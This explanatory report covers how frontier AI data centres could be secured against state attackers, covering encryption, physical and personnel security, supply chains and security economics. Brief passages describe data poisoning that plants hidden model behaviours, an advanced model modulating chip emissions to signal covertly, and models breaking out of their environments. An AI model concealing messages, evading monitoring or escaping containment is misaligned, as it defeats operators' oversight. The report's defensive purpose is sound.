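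Attestation proves that a genuine chip started up with approved firmware, but not that the firmware is free of bugs or that nobody has opened the case and attached a probe.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* distinguishes between using the technique to protect the customer's data and using it to protect the model. Protecting the model is important when one company owns the weights and another owns the chips. At Abilene, the technique could in principle let OpenAI run its models on Oracle's machines without trusting every Oracle administrator.

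Current hardware does not fully protect model weights and training runs. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking both depend on a protected area of the host processor, according to Thiergart and colleagues, so an attacker who breaks the host's protection also breaks the accelerator's. Commercial designs are also not meant to resist physical attacks. Manufacturers do not promise to stop a bribed technician with time alone at a rack, though bribing one is an obvious option for a state.

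In a composition attack, an attacker who controls the host runs a series of approved operations that are harmless individually but together leak data. Checking signatures doesn't prevent this, because every operation has a valid one. One remedy is to have the chip's firmware also check the order of operations. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, does this and leaves the host processor out of the trusted part of the system. Another remedy is to allow only large, pre-combined blocks of operations that engineers have checked as a whole. This needs no help from the chipmaker but makes the software harder to build.

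Chipmakers need years to add security features, so a company that wants them in 2029 has to negotiate now. Specialists seem to want them. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would do most for AI security. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth. Neither was among the six most cost-effective priorities, which were mostly cheaper work such as shared guidance and incident response plans.

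### RAND's secure inference data centre

The secure inference data centre that RAND proposed in August 2026 is easier to protect because it only runs finished models and so has much less to do.

The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, devices that physically allow data to flow in only one direction. An intruder who got malicious code in through an inward diode could not receive a reply through it. Answers still have to leave by some route, so a diode alone would not stop someone from hiding data in them.

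Where the parts have to exchange data, RAND wants formally verified protocols, meaning that engineers have proved mathematically that the rules for the exchange meet their specification. Proof is practical here because RAND keeps features to a minimum, and small systems are much easier to prove things about. But a proof covers only what is in the specification, so it wouldn't cover a tampered chip, for example, unless the engineers had thought to include one. In the presentation *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026), a RAND researcher and a safety consultant, looked for such gaps more systematically by applying a hazard-analysis method called STPA to an AI data centre under attack by a state. They concluded that only subject specialists could refine the results accurately.

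RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but acknowledges that its operating constraints limit its general use. The claim that engineers could build it today also needs qualifying, because RAND urges interested organisations to begin detailed design and prototyping, which suggests that a working facility is still some way off.

### Why training is harder to protect

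Training is harder to secure than running a finished model, which can use the same software for months. Researchers change training code constantly, and when a run fails they want to inspect and fix it immediately. Under the SL5 draft, each change to an enclave must be tested and signed first, which could make a ten-minute fix take a day. Training also takes in enormous amounts of outside data and produces checkpoints that are each as valuable as the model itself.

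The bandwidth limit and the rule against connecting enclaves directly make it hard for companies to train one model at several sites, which they may want to do, for example, when no single site has enough power. Sites that train together must regularly exchange gradients, which are used to update each copy of the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, one uncompressed set of gradients at two bytes each is 2 terabytes, the same size as the weights at that precision. At 10 kilobytes per second, a single exchange would take 6.3 years.

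A courier carrying one 2-terabyte disk a day moves data at an average of about 23 megabytes per second, more than 2,000 times the rate of the slow link. However, ordinary training exchanges gradients every few seconds or minutes, so daily deliveries would require a different way of training. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) could work with gradients exchanged daily on disks, but accept that training across sites may prove infeasible.

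The draft lists this among its main open questions and asks for evidence that would justify relaxing the rule. The answer depends largely on whether several encryptors in a row can secure a long-distance link against a state. Until that is settled, the draft favours companies that can fit a whole training run on one site. It is unclear how much of a campus the size of Abilene could form one enclave. The draft requires protected conduits for enclave traffic between buildings, which suggests that an enclave might extend beyond one building, but it leaves open whether to isolate enclaves by rack, room or building.

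### Sabotage of training

Limiting outbound bandwidth makes it harder to steal terabytes of model weights, but it does not protect against sabotage. A saboteur may need to get only a small amount of data into the cluster, and a training run has to accept data from outside.

The main worry is poisoned data, meaning examples that an attacker plants in material a developer is likely to collect so that the model learns a flaw or a hidden behaviour. Thiergart and colleagues treat such data as a form of malicious software. In their approach, all outside data first goes to a staging area physically separate from internal systems, where automated tools screen it. People then review some or all of what the tools flag. The developer records which version of the screening tool checked which data, so that it can check the data again when better tools arrive.

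The screening is the weak part. Thiergart and colleagues say that reliable detection is an unsolved research problem and that the best available tools are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Without better tools, the staging area has limited value, since data that passes a poor test ends up in the model.

Altered checkpoints are easier to catch. A company can compute a fingerprint of each checkpoint when saving it, store the fingerprint separately, and check the checkpoint against it before loading. This reveals any change made in storage, but not earlier sabotage through bad data or altered training code. Signed code and attestation reduce the risk of altered code, though an insider who can get a harmful change through testing can have it signed too.

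Testing the finished model gives limited protection against sabotage. A model that misbehaves only when it sees a particular phrase will pass every test that doesn't include the phrase. General damage is easier to notice, but the company may blame faulty chips or a bad research idea. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart was especially concerned about gradual, hard-to-detect sabotage, because a company could lose a great deal of time before noticing it.

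Spoiled training can be expensive even if the company eventually catches the problem. Written off over five years, the hardware at Abilene costs $17 million a day, so 60 days of spoiled training across the whole site would waste about $1 billion. An insurer would find that claim hard to assess because the machines would have run normally throughout.

### Encrypted links after December 2026

Encryptors, signed code and attestation all depend on sound mathematics. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, so the operator of an encrypted link cannot tell from the announcement whether its equipment is affected.

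*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA told operators of US national security systems to list all the public-key algorithms they use. An encrypted link typically uses a public-key algorithm first, to agree on a shared secret key, and then a faster cipher such as AES to scramble the traffic. If the public-key step fails, an eavesdropper who recorded the start of the conversation can read the rest. The faster cipher looks safer. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026), published in July, describes an improved attack on AES, but only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the one in use.

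The announcement shows a gap in the SL5 draft's rule about two encryptors. The draft requires them to come from different manufacturers, which makes a shared bug unlikely. But it doesn't require them to rely on different mathematics, so both may well use the same algorithm, and a mathematical weakness in it would defeat both at once. An operator could fix this by using one of the new post-quantum standards in one encryptor and a different method in the other. It could also avoid the public-key step by sending secret keys between sites by courier, as the draft already has companies do with bulk data.

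Relying only on the post-quantum standards would be less cautious than it sounds. Anthropic and OpenAI say the December weaknesses do not affect these standards. But Otto reports that a few days earlier Anthropic had published a separate, theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of them. The attack does not break the standards in practice, though Anthropic said it was now somewhat less confident in that mathematics over the long run.

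The NSA also warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic to decrypt later, as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). For an AI company, the danger depends on what data crosses its links and how quickly that data goes out of date. Weights decrypted in five months could be worth billions of dollars, but after five years they may be worth very little. Under the SL5 draft, full sets of weights never cross a link between sites, so an eavesdropper would get code and research results instead. Companies that copy weights between data centres over ordinary encrypted connections have more to lose.

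Signatures may be the harder problem, because many of them also depend on public-key algorithms. An attacker who could forge a company's signature could run any program inside an enclave, and one who could forge a chip's signature could pass off a fake accelerator as a real one. The NSA wants operators to prioritise firmware signatures and the keys built into hardware, because these may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. From 1 January 2027, new equipment for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms, but that rule does not cover ordinary commercial AI data centres.

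Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new post-quantum cryptography standards by the first half of 2027, and their critical systems earlier. Much of the hardware they use belongs to cloud companies. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined them in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which supports moving as soon as possible but sets no date. Software on those machines can change within months, but an accelerator with an older type of key built in may have to stay in service until its owner can afford to replace it.

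## Protecting the building, its power and cooling, its staff and its suppliers

An upload limit cannot stop someone from carrying a disk out the door, so the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues also sets rules for the building. It takes them from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US standard for SCIFs, the sealed rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, gives the construction details in *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020).

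### A data centre built like a SCIF

Thiergart and colleagues call the protected area a Red Zone. Every machine that can reach the protected models over a network has to be inside one. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous soundproofed barrier, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. The openings for pipes, power cables and air ducts must not leave a way through. This rule is probably harder to meet in a data centre than in a SCIF, because a hall full of accelerators needs far more of these openings than a room full of analysts.

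People enter a Red Zone through a vestibule, a small space between two interlocking doors, where sensors check that nobody has followed someone else in. Inside, at least two fully vetted people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including suppliers' technicians, needs a continuous escort and a log of what they do. Keeping two people in one Red Zone around the clock takes about ten full-time staff, not counting escorts for repair crews.

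The draft also requires TEMPEST measures, the US government's protections against the side-channel attacks described earlier. Metal shielding keeps radio signals in, and power conditioning stops outsiders from learning anything from the power line. Nobody may bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Machines that handle the protected models must also sit in shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The racks are shielded partly because an advanced model might be able to vary its chips' emissions to send a hidden message. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether racks inside a shielded room need the full 100 decibels.

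Few commercial sites are likely to have any of these protections. The Foundation for American Innovation found that, outside classified settings, current data centre standards rarely recommend enough control of emissions.

The draft requires hardened, alarmed conduits for all enclave traffic carried by cable between buildings, while the SCIF rules require them only for unencrypted traffic. The stricter rule looks more reasonable after the December 2026 announcement about weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

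### Which rules stop thieves and which stop saboteurs

Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, an operator chooses which parts of ICD 705 to apply based on the threats that concern it. These may be only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or may also include sabotage, models acting on their own and the theft of algorithms. The operator has to work out which measures address which threats, but the purpose of most measures is clear enough.

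Electromagnetic shielding protects secrets, above all encryption keys, but does almost nothing to stop sabotage. Soundproofing helps protect algorithms, which researchers discuss aloud, but not model weights, which run to terabytes and can't be overheard. Vestibules, alarms and the two-person rule protect against both theft and sabotage.

ICD 705 is designed to stop information from getting out, so it leaves out most of the measures needed only against sabotage. These include protecting the chillers, transformers and generators, which often stand outdoors, and the computers that control them. The draft lists the isolation of shared power, cooling and fire suppression as an open question. A cooling failure could therefore shut down the whole site even if a company built its Red Zones perfectly.

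The draft also lets a company's security chief certify its Red Zones, whereas a SCIF needs government approval. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance, and customers and insurers have good reason to ask the same.

Builders need to plan for all this early but often don't. The Security Industry Association (2025), a trade body whose members sell security equipment, says physical protection gets 5% or less of the construction budget at many data centres, and less than 1% at some large companies. For a $2 billion building, those shares are $100 million or less and under $20 million. The association has an interest in higher spending, but its other complaint, that companies now open one hall while builders are still working on the next, is harder to dismiss. Construction crews then work beside running servers, where a two-person rule is hard to enforce.

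No official US standard fills the gap yet, because the NIST draft covers only the computing environment. The agenda for NIST's July workshop (NIST, 2026) put operational technology, construction, power, physical security and personnel security into a single 75-minute breakout session.

### A cooling attack, step by step

A rack of modern accelerators can draw more than 100 kilowatts. Nearly all of it turns into heat, which liquid coolant carries away. If a rack's coolant were 200 litres of water (an invented but plausible figure) and the chillers stopped while the pumps kept running, the water would warm by about 30°C in four minutes. If the pumps stopped too, the chips would overheat sooner.

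An attacker could reach the cooling controller through an office network or a supplier's remote connection. Operators might see normal temperatures on the control screen throughout the attack. The chips have their own sensors, though, and slow down and then switch off when they get too hot. The most likely result is therefore a sudden shutdown with little damage, after which training resumes from the last checkpoint. Lasting damage requires either that these protections also fail or that the attacker targets the power equipment, where a ruined transformer could take far longer to replace than a server.

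According to the news site The Record, US agencies warned that the hacking group Volt Typhoon could use its access to manipulate the heating and cooling of server rooms. The agencies had also seen the group test access to operational technology with suppliers' default logins.

The attack on French supermarkets in October 2026 was similar. The shops had connected their refrigeration controllers to the internet so that contractors could check temperatures, and the attackers used some of them to start long defrost cycles. The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail* reports that 700 stores were affected. One manager in Normandy found freezers at 40°C, but restarted the equipment that day and lost €3,000 of food. Two stores in Alsace together lost €270,000 of food, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major French Supermarket Chains Hit by Cyber-Attack*.

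Danfoss, the Danish manufacturer, said most of the affected controllers were old models that no longer received security updates, according to AFP's *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026). Two months earlier, in August, the security firm Claroty had demonstrated that a compromised Danfoss controller could turn off the cooling while reporting false temperatures, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

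The route carries over well to data centres, which also have remote access for contractors, ageing controllers and the same product installed in many places. The physical effects would differ more. The attackers left the freezers' defrosting heaters on, but heat in a data centre comes from the accelerators, which turn themselves off if they overheat. A large data centre should also have technicians on duty at night, when a supermarket is empty.

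### Defending the plant

The first defence is to isolate the plant's controls. WilmerHale recommends separate networks for power, cooling, building controls, physical security, life safety, offices and tenants, so that an intruder in one can't easily reach another. It also recommends disabling remote access by default. A supplier that needs to get in should have approval for a limited time, a phishing-resistant login and someone monitoring the session. Old controllers need a retirement date. CISA's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure* advises operators to plan for equipment that outlives its manufacturer's support, which would have helped the French supermarkets.

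Separation can fail, so a site also needs protection that doesn't depend on software. A hard-wired trip is a switch with its own temperature or flow sensor that cuts the power when a reading passes a fixed limit. It has no network connection, so a hacker can't change the limit or fake the reading remotely. Programmable safety controllers can be hacked. In 2017, attackers put malware called Triton into the controllers that were supposed to shut down a Saudi petrochemical plant safely. They were discovered because they made a mistake that stopped the plant.

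A trip still causes an outage. With the five-year write-off used earlier, three idle days across the Abilene campus would waste about $50 million, while six months of repairs would waste about $3 billion. A badly set trip can also stop a healthy site, so engineers often use three sensors and cut the power only when at least two agree.

Manual operation is the next fallback. In December 2015, hackers whom the US later identified as Russian military intelligence opened circuit breakers at Ukrainian power companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. A data centre is easier to run by hand in one way, because everything is on one site. But there is much less time to act, and accelerators can be cooled manually only if the valves and pumps work without the controller and staff have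 practised using them. WilmerHale suggests testing whether a facility can run safely with no supplier support and no outside connection.

The availability of spare parts determines how long the worst outages last. At Abilene, one idle building wastes about $2 million a day, so a spare transformer costing $5 million (an assumed price) would pay for itself if it shortened one outage by three days. A second chiller protects a site if a bearing wears out in the first, but one attack can disable both if they have the same maker and firmware. WilmerHale therefore advises operators to check whether redundant systems share a supplier, firmware, substation or water source.

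Operators also need to test their recovery plans with real equipment. An article on the legal site Mondaq argues that operators can estimate recovery times only by rehearsing the switch to backups and timing it. It adds that the operator remains responsible for the plant whatever a lease says. Plans should also allow for damage from safety systems. When Iranian drones hit Amazon's Gulf data centres in March 2026, the fire suppression systems caused further water damage, according to Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas*.

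### Vetting staff without a government

Technicians who can operate pumps by hand can also sabotage them, so the defences depend on whom a company lets in. The SL5 draft assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to protected models and security-critical infrastructure. Each higher level adds checks and duties to those of the level below.

| Level | Checks | Duties |
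| --- | --- | --- |
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background disclosure form, periodic criminal checks, account audits | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Report foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Verified interviews with the person and their references | Acknowledge two-person approval, give notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Intensive monitoring of work on isolated systems | Special rules for people with custody of weights, restrictions after leaving |

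Companies repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone unescorted.

The disclosure form imitates the SF-86, the questionnaire for US security clearances. A company can check the answers only against sources that private firms can lawfully consult, so unlike the government, it can't search intelligence files for a candidate's name. Lying on the SF-86 is a federal crime, while someone who lies to an employer usually just loses the job. The draft also raises questions about how far companies can monitor staff under privacy laws in California and Illinois, and how they should screen people who are not US citizens.

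A company can't get security clearances for its staff simply by applying. Under the rules RAND describes, a US agency must sponsor the applicant, and the applicant must need classified information for official duties. An engineer who looks after a private company's model weights has no such need, however valuable the weights are. Thiergart and colleagues suggest classified contracts, information-sharing agreements or new legislation as ways around this. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme that would cover personnel and facility security as well as hardware and software.

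Even government-grade vetting would miss some insiders, because people change after they are hired. Linwei Ding began copying files after joining Google. A duty to report foreign contacts would have revealed Ding's application to a Shanghai talent plan only if Ding had complied. Monitoring what employees copy and requiring two people for sensitive work seem more likely to catch such a case than a better interview. A spy can defeat the two-person rule by recruiting both people, so NIST's guidance suggests rotating the pairs.

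### Suppliers and Chinese parts

Thiergart and colleagues want equipment buyers to keep lists of approved manufacturers, write security requirements into contracts that also bind subcontractors, and inspect critical parts with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. For accelerators, they want buyers to test a sample before accepting delivery, checking that the chips block the host processor and reject unsigned firmware.

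Sampling catches widespread tampering much better than a single altered part, which might be all a thief needs. If a buyer tests 5% of a shipment with a perfect test, it has a 92% chance of finding at least one altered part when there are 50, but only a 5% chance when there is one.

Firmware signatures prove that the manufacturer approved the code, so they stop a criminal who intercepts a delivery. They don't help if the manufacturer itself is the threat, or if its government can order it to sign malicious code. WilmerHale therefore advises buyers to trace where suppliers designed, built, programmed and serviced each piece of equipment, and who ultimately controls each supplier.

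China could tamper with the parts it sells or refuse to sell them. Tampering matters most for parts with electronics, such as cooling controllers and power units. A transformer is mostly copper and steel, so a buyer can greatly reduce the risk of tampering by fitting monitoring equipment from a trusted supplier. Inspection doesn't protect against a refusal to sell, and a simple transformer or length of cable can be as hard to replace as a more complex part. In the report that Perrigo described, the Harrises suggest that unexplained delays in deliveries of generators and transformers would be a sign that China is keeping them for its own data centres.

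Stockpiles can buy time, but they run out if every operator needs parts at once. The lasting remedy is to move production, which no single operator can do. IAPS wants governments to map which components come from China and then shift their production to more trusted countries. Meanwhile, US restrictions are growing. According to Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, agencies are already banning some foreign-made equipment that data centres use. WilmerHale points to Executive Order 14421, which covers equipment for the high-voltage grid but not for local distribution. The order's reach depends partly on decisions by the Department of Energy. Bans also make the shortage worse until other factories can meet demand.

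### Starting from the loss

Most security standards are catalogues of controls, and the SL5 draft is built on one, NIST's SP 800-53. An operator works through the list and an auditor can check it, but a site can have every listed control and still lack the one that would have prevented a disaster.

Comer and Young tried the opposite order for an AI data centre facing a state. Their method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), comes from safety engineering, where Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it. Applied to cooling, it would go roughly like this:

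1. Name an unacceptable loss, such as a site that is out of action for months.
2. Name the dangerous state that leads to it, here accelerators running without enough coolant.
3. List who or what controls the coolant and the power, including people and suppliers.
4. Find the commands that would create the danger, such as stopping the pumps while the racks are on.
5. Write a rule that must hold even if a controller is lying or broken: no coolant flow, no power.

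The rule leads straight to a hard-wired trip. A checklist that asked whether the controller had a strong password might never get there.

Comer and Young also removed every step and feature that the data centre didn't need, defined how each remaining controller had to behave, and repeated the process. The resulting site tolerates delays and interruptions, runs fixed software with no networking, accepts few physical deliveries and has almost nobody inside. It closely resembles the secure inference data centre that RAND proposed about four months later. Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited benefits.

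Their design also removes a conflict in the defences above. Manual operation needs skilled people on site at all hours, and any of them could be an insider threat. A facility that can tolerate downtime doesn't need them, because it can shut down safely and wait. A commercial cloud can't do this as easily, since its customers pay for it to stay on.

The evidence for STPA is still thin. Comer and Young report that it can help executives agree on a strategy in two days instead of two months, and they quote executives who liked it, but they offer no controlled comparison with a checklist. They also found that teams need a facilitator if they depart far from the standard process. The results depend on who takes part, so two teams could analyse the same building and write different rules. This makes STPA better for designing a site than for certifying one.

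## How much security operators have, and how much it pays them to buy

Most of the strongest defences described so far exist only as drafts and prototypes, and companies' current promises are more modest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a document that ties the company's precautions to how dangerous its models have become.

### What the developers promise

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it could not protect its models well enough before they reached the next level of danger. Since February 2026 it has argued that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company will do itself from what it recommends to the whole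 industry. It includes security at about RAND's SL4, for models that could do the work of top research teams, only as an industry-wide recommendation.

Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections for its own models. ASL-3, a level on the company's own scale, aims to protect model weights against most attackers. In May 2025 the company removed sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the standard's scope, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026). The standard therefore does not cover an engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service, though the company may do more about insiders than the standard requires.

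In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete most of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. In October it added goals for the physical security of data centres because it is building more of its own. The company calls these public goals rather than firm commitments.

OpenAI describes its security mainly by listing certificates and controls. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, cites the ISO 27001 family of security standards and SOC 2 Type II, an audit of whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. OpenAI also encrypts unreleased weights, logs access to them and requires several people to approve it. These measures are sensible, but outsiders can't tell from a certificate which of RAND's attackers the company could withstand.

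OpenAI's separate *Preparedness Framework* requires extra safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability. The April 2025 version did not yet specify those safeguards, as the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might be Critical for hacking. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so it may have built a Critical model before it had finished working out its rules for one.

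The available evidence on Google DeepMind is older. IFP reports that the company planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 is not meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. The plan comes from version 2.0 of Google's framework, published in early 2025, which Google has since revised.

The security of GPU clouds is harder to rate, because a company that only rents out chips has no models to write a safety framework about. CoreWeave tells investors about its penetration tests and incident-response plans, but there seems to be no public estimate of any GPU cloud's RAND level. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued in November 2025 that model weights are at most as secure as the cloud company that holds them. It concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security commitments, because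 spies inside its cloud suppliers could get at the weights. An Anthropic employee disputed that conclusion, but the premise about cloud companies is hard to deny.

### What outside experts estimate

Three public estimates use RAND's scale:

| Estimate | Source | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI company meets SL3 | Belfield | September 2024 |
| Most leading developers are finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, a few are starting on SL4, and some are much lower | Thiergart | May 2025 |
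| OpenAI and Anthropic are at or slightly below SL3 | Assessments reported by the *Financial Times* | December 2026 |

The oldest estimate is in Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which cites RAND's scale but gives no company-by-company evidence. Thiergart named no companies and described the figures as a personal estimate, since no developer publishes its security level. Anthropic says the most recent assessors had no access to its systems.

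Taken at face value, the estimates suggest that the leading developers have moved up by less than one level in just over two years. They could have moved further, because three sets of outsiders made the estimates and may have used different standards. None of the estimates puts any company as a whole at SL4, the lowest level meant to stop most state operations.

Staying at the same security level also takes more work than it used to, because AI agents have made attacks cheaper. A company that has kept its 2024 defences unchanged may now be at a lower level.

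### Where the standard checklists fail

In its gap analysis of February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation examined the standards that OpenAI cites, along with NIST's main catalogues and the Cloud Security Alliance's control lists. Its main finding was that these standards weren't written with AI training in mind. The Foundation still considers many of the controls essential, but lists six main gaps: internal traffic, the management plane, hardware and its suppliers, checkpoints, incident response and physical security.

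Internal traffic is the hardest to secure. The networks between accelerators lack the usual inspection points, and they carry too much traffic for an operator simply to add them. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators, each sending 400 gigabits a second to other racks, would need 40,000 firewalls if each firewall could inspect a terabit a second. These are round but plausible figures. Any delay the firewalls added would also slow the whole run, because the chips wait for each other's results. An intruder already inside the cluster can therefore move around with little chance of passing through an inspection point.

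The management plane is easier to protect, but operators usually give it too little priority. The Foundation for American Innovation wants them to treat it as Tier 0, security engineers' term for the few systems that would give an attacker control of everything else. This means a separate network, tightly controlled access to the baseboard management controllers, and checks on the companies that write their firmware.

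The standards don't name model checkpoints, so a rule to protect critical data covers them only if someone has listed them as critical. An auditor could therefore approve a company that guards its customer database closely but keeps copies of its best model in ordinary storage. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends giving checkpoint storage the same protection as the most privileged systems.

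Responding to an intrusion also costs more than the standards allow for. The usual advice is to isolate the affected machines and investigate. Stopping every machine at Abilene for a week to investigate would waste about $120 million, so managers will be tempted to keep training and hope the alarm was false. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests writing response plans in advance for weight theft, poisoned checkpoints and altered training data.

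The gap analysis proposes that operators start with the strictest NIST baseline, note each control that can't work on an accelerator network, and find a substitute for it. It covers only training sites with a single owner and a single tenant, so a site like Abilene, which has a landlord, a cloud provider and a developer, probably has more gaps than the analysis lists. Guo and Tomlinson's NIST draft, which was open for comment until 25 September 2026, covers a wider range of sites.

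### The Gordon-Loeb model

Without a suitable standard, each operator has to decide for itself how much security to buy. In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, two accounting professors at the University of Maryland, published a simple way to work this out. A company that spends nothing extra has a chance v of a breach each year, and a breach costs it L. Spending z lowers the chance to S(z). The net benefit is the fall in expected loss minus the spending:

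(v − S(z)) × L − z

The company should keep spending as long as another dollar saves more than a dollar of expected loss.

As an example with invented numbers, let v be 2%, L be $5 billion and the chance of a breach be v/(z+1), with z in millions of dollars. Spending $1 million then halves the risk, and spending $9 million cuts it to a tenth.

1. With no extra spending, the expected loss is 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million a year.
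2. After spending z, it is 100/(z+1) million dollars.
3. One more million then saves about 100/(z+1)² million dollars.
4. That equals $1 million when z+1 is 10, so the best spend is $9 million a year.

At that point the chance of a breach is 0.2% and the expected loss is $10 million a year. The company has spent $9 million to cut its expected loss by $90 million and has no financial reason to spend more.

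If a theft also harmed national security and other companies, so that the loss to society was $50 billion, the same calculation would put the best amount to spend at about $31 million. If the company stopped at $9 million, society would still face an expected loss of $100 million a year. Spending another $22 million would cut that to about $32 million, but the company would pay the whole cost and get a tenth of the benefit.

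A loss L ten times as large justifies only about three and a half times as much spending, because each extra million buys less protection than the one before. A tenfold error in v has the same effect as a tenfold error in L. Nobody knows either number to within a factor of ten, so the model is more useful for showing the gap between private and public interests than for setting a budget.

The result also depends on how much protection a dollar buys. Spending $1 million seems unlikely to halve the risk from a hostile intelligence service. The next table keeps v and both losses the same but varies the spending needed to halve the risk.

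| Spending that halves the risk | Best spend for the company | Best spend for society |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | $9 million | $31 million |
| $10 million | $22 million | $90 million |
| $100 million | Nothing | $216 million |

As protection gets more expensive, the company first spends more on it and then gives up, while the best amount for society to spend keeps rising. The gap between the two is therefore widest for defences against states, which are the most expensive kind.

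Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in April 2026 and paused most new product features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer, and the company's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. Assuming each engineer cost $500,000 a year and the work took three months, the salaries alone came to about $19 million. In the first version of the example, a company would spend that much only if its expected loss were about $400 million a year, four times the figure used above. Anthropic apparently thinks it has more to lose than the example assumes, although the work also served other purposes, such as keeping its own models from breaking out.

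### Where the model breaks down

Gordon and Loeb also showed that, for two broad families of breach functions, the best amount to spend is never more than about 37% (1/e) of the expected loss. In the first example that limit is $37 million, well above the $9 million the company should spend. Some security managers use 37% as a rule of thumb, but the limit doesn't hold for every breach function.

It fails, for instance, when a partial defence gives no protection. Suppose that a state can always use whichever route remains open, and that closing the last one costs $60 million. Spending $30 million then achieves nothing, while spending $60 million removes an expected loss of $100 million, so the company should spend 60% of the expected loss. If closing the last route costs $150 million, the company should spend nothing, even though society would save $1 billion a year. This may describe defence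 against state attackers better than a smooth curve does. Anthropic's roadmap also says that security depends on the strength of the weakest link.

Gordon and Loeb also treat the threat as fixed, like the chance of a flood, but an attacker can look at the defences before choosing a target. A state that would accept any leading model will go to the developer with the weakest protection, so some of one company's security spending only moves the danger to a competitor. Society gains less from that spending than the company does, which is an argument for common minimum standards. A state that wants one particular model will put more effort into the attack rather than switch targets, and RAND's top class of attacker can spend up to $1 billion on an operation.

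The model also counts only spending on security. It leaves out the work that security measures prevent, which may be the largest cost of SL5.

### What SL5 would cost

The only published cost figure for SL5 seems to be IFP's estimate that full-scale, government-owned SL5 sites would need "tens of billions in funding", which IFP doesn't break down. Abilene cost about $31 billion with ordinary commercial security, so much of IFP's figure probably covers buildings and chips that an AI company would have to buy anyway. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to how much the security itself would add to the cost.

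Suppose, for illustration, that SL5 added 5% to the cost of a site like Abilene. That would be about $1.6 billion, or $310 million a year over five years. The company in the earlier example had an expected loss of $100 million a year, so it wouldn't buy SL5 even if SL5 removed the risk completely. Society's expected loss was $1 billion a year, so SL5 would be worth buying to society if it removed more than about a third of the risk.

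Slower research could easily cost more than the construction. If SL5 rules made a site like Abilene 10% less productive, the wasted hardware alone would cost about $620 million a year, and SL5 would have to remove more than 90% of the risk to be worth it for society. Thiergart, who wants developers to be able to reach SL5, said in 2025 that the strict separation of information usual in secret government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. Thiergart also doubted that many leading engineers would move to the desert to work beside the data centres.

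In February 2026 Anthropic proposed a small-scale model of its research environment under extreme security, including isolated networks, to see how much work would slow down. It planned to list the components and estimate costs by 15 May, but postponed this to 30 September because it wanted the staff for ordinary security hardening, according to its *Previous goals* (2026). In May it also said that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive.

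In October, Anthropic reported that it had built the prototype and was running real kinds of work in it to measure the lost productivity. It has published no figure for that loss, and at the time of the report it had put little effort into the matching physical security. It plans to run some finished models in isolated environments soon, which fits RAND's view that running finished models is the easier place to start.

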